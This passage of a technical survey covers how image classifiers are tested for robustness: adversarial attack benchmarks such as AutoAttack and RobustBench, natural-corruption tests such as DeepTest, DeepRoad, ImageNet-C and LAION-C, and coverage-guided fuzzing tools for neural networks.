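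Croce and Hein designed *AutoAttack* to need no tuning, because poorly chosen settings can make a defence look stronger than it is. It runs four fixed attacks and counts a seed as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two of them use an improved PGD, which begins with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

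One of these two attacks also replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

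The results for two defended CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack isn't enough. One defence controls where the boundaries between classes lie, and the other (k-winners-take-all) keeps only the strongest signals in each layer.

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy with boundary control | Accuracy with k-winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged images | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual loss | 79.67% | 39.99% |
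| Improved PGD, scale-free loss | Follows the gradient of the loss above | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the class | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using class scores but no gradients | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | Counts a failure if any of the four finds one | 40.22% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners network, and the cross-entropy attack found almost none for the other network. Dividing the second network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better, which confirms that the scores had been masking the gradient.

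Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the affected papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences, so carelessness can't fully explain the gaps.

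AutoAttack is only a search and can miss attacks, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. More restarts of two of its own attacks later reduced the k-winners network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences. A mathematical certificate can supply a lower bound. For one MNIST network in their comparison, the certificate proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%, leaving only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Bounds this close are harder to get on photographs without losing a lot of ordinary accuracy.

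*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to assemble the set of attacks, in an attempt to improve on AutoAttack's four manually selected ones. But *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

### The best scores so far

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank defended networks on public leaderboards. They list each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if somebody has found a stronger attack. In April 2026, the highest best-known accuracy for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 was 73.71%. That network, from a 2024 paper, classified 93.68% of unchanged images correctly. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scored 94.78% on unchanged images and 0.0% under attack.

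Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on this list, and the best entry from 2019 scores 59.53%. Progress since then has depended heavily on extra training data, and the leading network used 300 million synthetic images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work on such scaling found that scores level off near 90%, partly because some images in the permitted region also fool people.

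MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 list, 75.28%, but that score is misleading. MeanSparse takes the 73.71% network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. An adapted attack, which replaces this operation with a smoother one when calculating gradients, reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The same happened on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. MeanSparse raised the leading network's score from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%.

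*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a top ImageNet score of 62.12% with a smaller budget of 4/255. That score also belongs to a MeanSparse network and comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboards can't show whether anyone has done better since.

All these scores depend on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one method of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same answer.

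Robust networks also make more mistakes on unchanged images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 was about the same when those comparisons were excluded.

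Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack is as strong as those in the test, the robust 73.71% network gives more correct answers overall than the ordinary network from the same leaderboard once attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. Against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores 99.5% on unchanged images, the break-even point is about 7%, assuming that classifier also fails under every attack.

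### AdvGAN: learning to attack in one pass

PGD starts from scratch for every seed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, instead trained a second network to produce the changes. Their system, AdvGAN, has three parts. The generator $G$ receives a seed $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$. A discriminator tries to tell the altered image $x + G(x)$ from real ones, and the network under attack classifies it. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a combined loss:

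$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first term is small when the network under attack gives the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second is small when the discriminator can't recognize the altered image as a fake. The third penalizes large changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

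The third term is zero while the Euclidean size of the change stays below a chosen bound $c$, and grows beyond that. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight realism and size relative to attack success. Because the third term is only a penalty, the generator can exceed $c$ if the other terms improve enough, whereas PGD's projection enforces a strict limit.

AdvGAN needs the target's gradients to train its generator. Once trained, the generator can alter any new seed in a single pass without access to the target. Xiao and colleagues produced 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds, not counting the time spent training the generator. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and a slow optimization method took over three hours.

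If the attacker can only send queries, AdvGAN trains a copy to imitate the target's outputs and then attacks the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images may behave differently from the target on altered ones, so AdvGAN alternates between updating the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the target's outputs for the new altered images.

This speed suits a tester who wants to find many failures with little compute. The generator is less useful for measuring robust accuracy, because it makes only one attempt per seed.

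### Attacks in the physical world

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to change the scene in front of it, which restricts the attack in other ways. Sharif and colleagues, for example, fooled face-recognition systems in 2016 with printed spectacle frames. The wearer could control only the frames, and their pattern had to use colours that a printer can reproduce and details large enough for the camera to pick up.

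A printed pattern can't adapt to each photograph either. It has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so the attacker looks for a single pattern with a high average loss over many views:

$$\max_{p \in P}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[L(\theta, t(x, p), y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of patterns the attacker can print and place, $D$ is the distribution of viewing conditions, and $t(x,p)$ is the picture the camera takes of scene $x$ with pattern $p$ under conditions $t$. Croce and Hein used the same kind of averaging to attack networks with a random component, taking the mean of 20 gradients at each step.

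But a physical attacker doesn't need to keep the change small. DeepBillboard, which designs roadside advertisements to make self-driving cars steer wrongly, can use the whole surface of a billboard and any printable colours. Drivers will see the advertisement but won't find it suspicious.

### Do real attackers stay inside the region?

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers aren't limited to tiny pixel changes. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past an automatic filter can crop it, put a border round it or write across it. The altered photograph only has to remain useful to its viewers, who may not mind an obvious change. Attackers can also change the colours. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which shifting hue and saturation, but not brightness, reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%.

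Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019 that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement that testers can measure. It is a minimum requirement when the attacker can edit the file. An attacker with more options can still make tiny changes, so a network that scores 73.71% within the small region can't score higher when larger changes are also allowed. A low score is therefore a bad sign for a photograph filter even if no attacker uses invisible noise.

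Searching a small region around each seed doesn't model an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign. That attacker can't adjust thousands of pixels across the whole image, so a network could fail every test in the small region and still classify every stickered sign correctly.

A measurable limit is practical because two laboratories can both apply 8/255 and compare their results. There is no agreed formula for "still useful to the people who look at it". Mądry and colleagues chose the region partly for this precision. They regarded robustness within it as a "stepping stone" and called for better measures of what looks similar to people.

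However, the evidence is mixed on whether resistance to pixel noise is a stepping stone to broader robustness. In the rotation experiments described earlier, an MNIST network trained to resist pixel noise did much worse than an ordinary one under the worst rotation and shift, a kind of change that any camera could produce.

The standard test also assumes that the attacker can compute attacks on the network itself, which an outsider may not be able to do. Mądry and colleagues therefore also tested their CIFAR-10 network with attacks computed on other networks. When they ran PGD on an independently trained copy that had also received adversarial training, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they ran it on the network itself. When the copy had been trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, slightly below the 87.3% on unaltered images.

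## The natural-variation view: weather, blur, rotation and other expected changes

Most cameras are never attacked, but nearly all of them sometimes operate in poor light, in bad weather or with a dirty lens. Researchers who test for natural variation therefore change a seed in ways that the world or the sensor might change it. They usually choose the conditions and their strengths in advance and report an average rather than the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that speech-recognition researchers already worked this way, testing mostly with street noise, background chatter and wind and paying less attention to adversarial sound.

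### DeepTest: changing the weather for a steering network

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by Udacity, an online school. Each network predicts a steering angle from a car's camera images. DeepTest adds a constant to every pixel value to change the brightness, and multiplies every value by a constant to change the contrast. It shifts, rotates, scales or slants the picture to imitate a different camera angle or objects that have moved. It also blurs the picture and uses Photoshop filters to add fog and rain.

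A classifier either keeps its answer or changes it, but a steering angle can move slightly without any danger. Tian and colleagues therefore set a tolerance based on the error that the network already makes on unaltered images:

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human-labelled angle for seed $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's prediction after change $t$, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses $\lambda$. Angles are scaled so that 1 is 25 degrees, the contest car's maximum steering angle. One network, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06, so with $\lambda = 5$ its squared error may reach 0.30. A prediction can therefore be wrong by 0.55, or about 14 degrees, before it counts as a failure.

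The number of failures depends heavily on $\lambda$. For the three networks together, DeepTest reported the following.

| $\lambda$ | Chauffeur's tolerance | Failures under simple changes | Failures in rain | Failures in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 degrees | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 14 degrees | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19 degrees | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

The rule is also more lenient towards worse networks. Epoch had a mean squared error of 0.10, which allowed it to be wrong by almost 18 degrees at $\lambda = 5$, so the failure counts don't compare the networks fairly.

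The column for simple changes is also hard to interpret because rotating a picture by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, and nobody has labelled the new one. Tian and colleagues therefore counted failures for a given setting, such as a 6-degree rotation, only if the network's average error at that setting stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter removes settings where the old label probably no longer applies. But it also removes any setting where the label still applies and the network fails on most images, so 330 could be a severe undercount.

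With $\lambda = 5$, Tian and colleagues found 6,339 failures, including 820 on images that combined several changes. They inspected the reported failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective. Failures varied widely by network and weather. Rambo failed 4,112 times in fog, nearly two thirds of the total, but only 27 times in rain, while Chauffeur failed 650 times in rain and 201 times in fog.

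### DeepRoad: learned rain and snow

DeepTest's weather images don't look very realistic. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) complained that its fog was a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain was lines drawn over a dry scene. Real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. Snow is harder still to imitate with a filter because it changes the road and the trees in different ways. If a network fails on an unrealistic image, the tester can't tell whether the network or the image is at fault.

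DeepRoad instead learns what bad weather looks like from video. Pairs of photographs showing the same scene in sunshine and in snow are hard to get, so it uses UNIT, a method that learns from two unrelated sets of images. An encoder turns a sunny image into a compact code that describes the scene, and a generator for snowy images turns the code back into a picture:

$$x' = G_{\text{snow}}\big(E_{\text{sun}}(x)\big)$$

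The system is trained to meet three requirements. Encoding an image and decoding it in its own weather should reproduce the image. A discriminator network should be unable to tell translated images from real ones. An image translated from sun to snow and back should match the original, which discourages the system from generating a different road. The training images came from Udacity's sunny driving footage and from YouTube videos, with 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain.

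The test is a metamorphic relation, so it needs no human label. A failure is any image where the predicted angle moves by more than a chosen bound $\epsilon$:

$$|h(x') - h(x)| > \epsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues counted these failures in three networks from the same contest, once with a bound of 10 degrees and once with a bound of 40:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
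|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman ranked below the other two networks in the contest but was the steadiest in both kinds of weather, so performance on clear roads would have been a poor guide to choosing a network for winter.

In the rain images, every Autumn prediction that moved by more than 10 degrees also moved by more than 40, which suggests that the network had stopped working altogether. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it failed because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that DeepRoad translates each frame separately, while Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames. If the added rain changes from one frame to the next, Autumn could register that change as violent motion, which a real wet road would not cause. Making each image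 more realistic would not necessarily prevent this error.

### ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions at five severities

Results from different tools are hard to compare when each tool simulates fog differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich created a fixed set of altered images, ImageNet-C, so that everyone could run the same test. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 altered versions of each image.

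| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the randomness of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, the time of day |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching, enlargement, file compression |

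Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on changes it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four other corruptions for tuning networks, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

The score allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

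$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is the baseline. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better.

In an invented example, a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities, which add up to 215. AlexNet's are 60, 66, 74, 80 and 90%, which add up to 370. The corruption error for fog is 215/370, or 58.1%. If the sums for JPEG compression are 195 and 300, its corruption error is 65.0%. With only these two corruptions, the mCE would be their average, 61.6%.

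A network can get a good mCE just by being accurate on all images. The *relative* version therefore subtracts the error on unaltered images from every term, leaving only the increase in error caused by the corruption. Suppose the network in the example gets 24% of unaltered images wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong. The relative corruption error for fog is then $(215 - 5 \times 24)/(370 - 5 \times 44)$, or 63.3%.

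### Early and recent scores

The relative version changed the picture of progress in 2019.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made little more than half as many mistakes as AlexNet on unaltered images, but it lost slightly more accuracy under corruption. Its mCE was better because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. The DenseNet and ResNeXt designs improved on both measures, and the larger ResNeXt was more robust than the smaller one.

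Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often the prediction flipped. When an image gradually changed size, the predictions of a network called ResNet-18 flipped between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. A defence called adversarial logit pairing reduced such flips by 41% in a test on smaller images, although attackers had already found ways round it. So training against attacks can help with ordinary changes even when it fails to stop attacks, but it made the digit classifier in the rotation experiments worse.

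Image models have since changed a great deal, mainly because developers train them on far more data. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, a large image model trained without labels, had the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models compared. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad classes. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60%, and large models lost little accuracy as severity rose. These accuracies aren't comparable with the mCE figures from 2019, because choosing among 16 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000 and because accuracy, unlike mCE, isn't calculated relative to AlexNet.

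Researchers now run similar tests on models that accept both images and text. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C approach to a wide range of tasks for these models. Model size predicts robustness less reliably here than it did among the early classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* concludes that robustness does not depend on the number of parameters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a separate benchmark with 14 corruptions, where robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

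### LAION-C: corruptions that the web doesn't contain

Li and colleagues think that good scores on ImageNet-C no longer show that a model can handle kinds of corruption it didn't see in training. ImageNet's training photographs were mostly clean, so blur and heavy compression were new to a network trained on them. Recent models are trained on collections such as LAION, which contain hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so these models may cope with blur only because they have seen a lot of it.

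Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur even on the web:

- *Mosaic* rebuilds the picture from small images of similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts horizontal strips of the picture and their colours.
- *Vertical lines* redraws it as bent line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with overlapping figures.
- *Stickers* pastes patches of other images over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares.

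Each distortion has five strengths, and at the highest, either people or a standard image model does no better than guessing. The set contains about 131,000 altered images, made from 273 photographs for each of 16 classes.

To show that these images are less familiar, Li and colleagues measured how far each test set lay from LAION in the features that an image model extracts. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is also harder, but difficulty is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, since a distortion can be hard because it destroys the object in the picture. To check for this, they trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of the images still contained enough information to classify them.

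Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and 2 seconds to choose a class. The best model did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did far better on the other three distortions, whereas earlier studies had found that people did much better than machines. However, models and people tended to make mistakes on different images, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models were using clues in the background.

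Whether ImageNet-C is out of date depends on what the tester wants to know. It has become a poor test of how a model handles the unfamiliar. But it is still useful to the developer of a road camera who wants to know whether the network works in fog, even if the network learned to do so from foggy photographs on the web. LAION-C is not suited to that purpose, because distortions such as its mosaics of tiny pictures don't occur on roads.

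### How severe should a change be?

Any condition can be made so severe that nobody could recognize the object, and we learn little about a network when it fails at that severity. ImageNet-C has five severity levels, which its designers chose by hand. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) instead set the limit by experiment, on the principle that a network should cope with any change that doesn't affect people's answers.

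They couldn't state the limit as a filter setting, because the same setting affects images differently. Extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and hide one in a bright photograph. They therefore measure the visible damage to each image:

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if people can't see the change, or it improves the image} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

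Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. A value of $\Delta_v$ near 1 therefore means little of the original quality is left.

About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. For each of eight changes, Hu and colleagues found the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour changes. The network's accuracy on images within the limit must be at least as high as on unaltered ones. A second requirement covers the consistency of its predictions and needs no labels.

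None of the 13 networks met either requirement with 95% confidence. The requirements allow no loss at all, so even a small shortfall counts as a failure. For frost, ResNet-50 needed 99.57% accuracy and reached 99.07%. Testing the second requirement also revealed a weakness that accuracy had hidden, because one network ranked second of seven for accuracy on JPEG-compressed images but last for keeping its predictions the same.

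The experiment also showed that ImageNet-C's severity levels don't match the limits of what people can recognize. Its brightest images go beyond the human limit, while its frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise stop short of it. A network can therefore be penalized for misclassifying images that people also get wrong, and not be tested on more heavily frosted images that people get right.

These limits apply only to the task and kind of image used in the experiment. For the small, blurry pictures in CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a developer with a different camera would have to repeat the experiment. Human performance is also better as a minimum than as a target, because the best models in the LAION-C study recognized partly covered objects more accurately than people did.

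### Who chooses the conditions?

All these tests rely on a hand-written list of changes, which can leave things out. Tian and colleagues admit that theirs may not cover all realistic cases. Soon after ImageNet-C appeared, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) proposed a different set of corruptions, intended to represent real applications better.

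Hu and colleagues tried to choose image changes more systematically. They started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways a computer vision system can go wrong, and kept the 954 that could affect a single image. Of the 50 image changes in two standard collections, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist. They tested eight, after removing changes that can't vary smoothly and those that covered the same hazard as another. The checklist shows how many hazards these changes leave out, but researchers still have to find ways to simulate them.

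Developers can also prepare for a fixed list of corruptions. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that some training methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because their altered training images resembled the test corruptions. The four spare corruptions and the rule against training on the main 15 can't prevent this when the resemblance is accidental.

The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich refer to real-world frequency when they define robustness as an average over corruptions. As an invented example, suppose network A gets 10% of foggy images and 30% of dark ones wrong, while network B gets 32% and 12% wrong. With equal weights, A's error rate is slightly lower, at 20% against 22%. But if darkness is nine times as common as fog, A's error rate is 28% and B's is 14%. Hu and colleagues recognize the same weakness in their own tests, which sample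 all settings evenly, and note that heavy snow matters less to a car in the tropics.

A score can also differ from performance in use for reasons other than equal weights. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corruption as unexpected. After an hour of driving through fog, a car whose software can adapt has had time to do so.

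The usual reply is that naming a condition gives an engineer a specific problem to fix. This is true of the separate results for each corruption, which the mCE averages together. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness but 89% for frosted glass, so replacing AlexNet with it would help a lot in changing daylight but very little behind a textured window. In the two-network example, B's owner could collect foggy photographs, add another sensor or keep the vehicle off the road in fog. The owner could make any of these decisions without a complete list of conditions or the exact frequency of fog, although knowing how often each condition occurs would help the owner decide which problem to fix first.

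DeepTest provides some evidence that such repairs work. Tian and colleagues retrained the Epoch network with some of their artificial rain and fog images and tested it on others. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it also improved slightly on the original images. Real fog would be a harder test, since the test images came from the same filters as the training images. Repairs can also be narrow. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to others. An engineer whose camera shakes therefore needs images with motion blur, because a good result on out-of-focus images may not carry over.

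## The coverage view: mutating seeds to exercise more of the network

A list of weather conditions contains only what its author thought of. Software engineers find gaps in their tests another way, by recording which lines or branches of a program the tests run. The share that the tests run is called *code coverage*. If no test runs a line, a bug on that line can't show up in the results.

*Fuzzing* can use this measurement to guide a search for new inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes an input file at random and runs the program on it. If the changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it. *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Zhi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that such tools have found thousands of bugs in real programs.

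Researchers began applying the idea to neural networks in 2017, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on it. Ordinary code coverage helps little here because almost any image runs the same code. The tools instead record the outputs of the network's neurons, small units that each combine their inputs using learned weights to produce a number. They look for images that cause activity no earlier test has caused, on the assumption that new activity is more likely to reveal new mistakes.

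### What counts as covered

*Neuron coverage*, the first such measure, came with DeepXplore in 2017. It counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$,

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage doesn't measure how far above or below the threshold a neuron's output has been. The finer *k-multisection coverage* divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test has reached.

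Suppose the outputs of four neurons, A to D, each ranged from 0 to 1 during training. The threshold is 0.5. With $k$ set to 4, the four neurons have 16 sections in total.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Neuron coverage so far | 4-section coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/16 = 25% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3/4 = 75% | 7/16 = 44% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4/4 = 100% | 7/16 = 44% |

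The second test activates neuron B for the first time. It also reaches new sections for B, C and D, but A's output of 0.8 falls in the same section as its earlier 0.9. The third test completes neuron coverage but adds nothing to 4-section coverage, because D's output of 1.3 lies outside the training range. A separate measure, *neuron boundary coverage*, counts such outputs. Each test can reach only one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage needs at least $k$ tests. Researchers commonly set $k$ to 1,000 or more.

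A network can look thoroughly tested or barely tested depending on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured neuron coverage in a 56-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. The original test images covered 95% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75.

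*Surprise* measures compare the outputs of many neurons, taken together, with their outputs for the training images. One version estimates how densely the training images fill the region around a test $x$, written $\hat f(x)$, and scores the test as $-\log \hat f(x)$. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. *Surprise coverage* divides the scores up to some limit into equal intervals and counts those that contain at least one test, so a set scores well if it ranges from familiar images to very strange ones. A simpler related measure, *latent space class dispersion* (LSCD), is the average distance between the tests and the centre of their class in the training data.

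### How three tools choose their tests

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It goes through the seeds in order, returning to the first after the last, and treats each one as follows:

1. Check that all the networks assign the seed to the same class $c$.
2. Pick one network $j$ at random, and a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet.
3. Change the image in small steps to increase the sum below.
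4. Limit each step to permitted changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture.
5. When one network disagrees with the others, save the image and update the coverage record.

The sum is

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)_c$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network $j$ away from an answer that the others keep. The last term activates the new neuron, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Like a metamorphic relation, the comparison between networks needs no label for the new image, but it can't detect a mistake that all of them make.

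TensorFuzz tests a single network and doesn't need gradients. It keeps a queue of images, which at first contains only the seeds. To choose the next image, it picks at random among the five newest entries and one more drawn from the whole queue. It changes that image and records the outputs of a chosen layer. If these outputs are further than a set distance from all those recorded before, it adds the new image to the end of the queue. The five newest entries therefore get at least five sixths of the turns, so the search tends to follow a few seeds through many generations of changes.

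DeepHunter also keeps a queue, but prefers images that have had few turns. It chooses image $s$ with probability

$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - g(s)/\gamma & \text{if } g(s) < (1-p_{\min})\,\gamma \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of turns the image has had, $\gamma$ controls how quickly the probability falls, and $p_{\min}$ is its lowest value. With $\gamma = 20$ and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, a new image has a probability of 1. After 5 turns it has 0.75, and from 18 turns onwards 0.1. DeepHunter records altered images that the network misclassifies as failures and puts those that raise coverage in the queue.

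Whether a failure represents ordinary use or an attack depends mainly on the permitted changes, which the tester can swap while keeping the same coverage measure. Zhi and colleagues ran DeepHunter and TensorFuzz with pixel-level changes, limiting how many pixels could change and by how much. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) used fog, rain, blur, brightness and contrast without a limit on pixel distance, because such a limit would rule out many realistic changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues added neuron coverage to PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, so their images belong with the attacks.

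A coverage-guided search keeps images that cause new activity, which can include unrecognizable ones, and changes them again, so an image may accumulate several changes. Even with a list of natural changes, the search doesn't sample conditions as often as they occur in use or look for the worst one, so the share of failures among its images measures neither average accuracy nor robust accuracy.

### The starting seeds can decide the result

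Papers on these tools usually report how many failures each tool found. DeepXplore's developers started from 2,000 randomly selected seeds and DeepHunter's from 1,000. In 2023, Zhi and colleagues did the first systematic study of how much the selection of seeds matters, using more than 14,000 test runs of 5,000 iterations each. The runs covered four image collections, eight networks and seven test generators, including two versions each of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz and a random tester that ignores coverage.

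They chose seeds in several ways. One way used the network's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest class probabilities. If a network gives a picture a 55% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, the gap is 0.15, and a small change to the picture may make 8 the more likely class. They also chose seeds that together covered as many neurons as possible. The table shows results for DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage, starting from 500 images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

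| How the seeds were chosen | Final neuron coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 56.1% | 19,590 |
| To maximize coverage | 64.7% | 5,448 |
| At random | 58.5% | 4,863 |
| Highest confidence | 57.0% | 3,158 |

Every row used the same network, tool and number of iterations, but low-confidence seeds produced six times as many failures as high-confidence ones and ended with the lowest coverage in the table.

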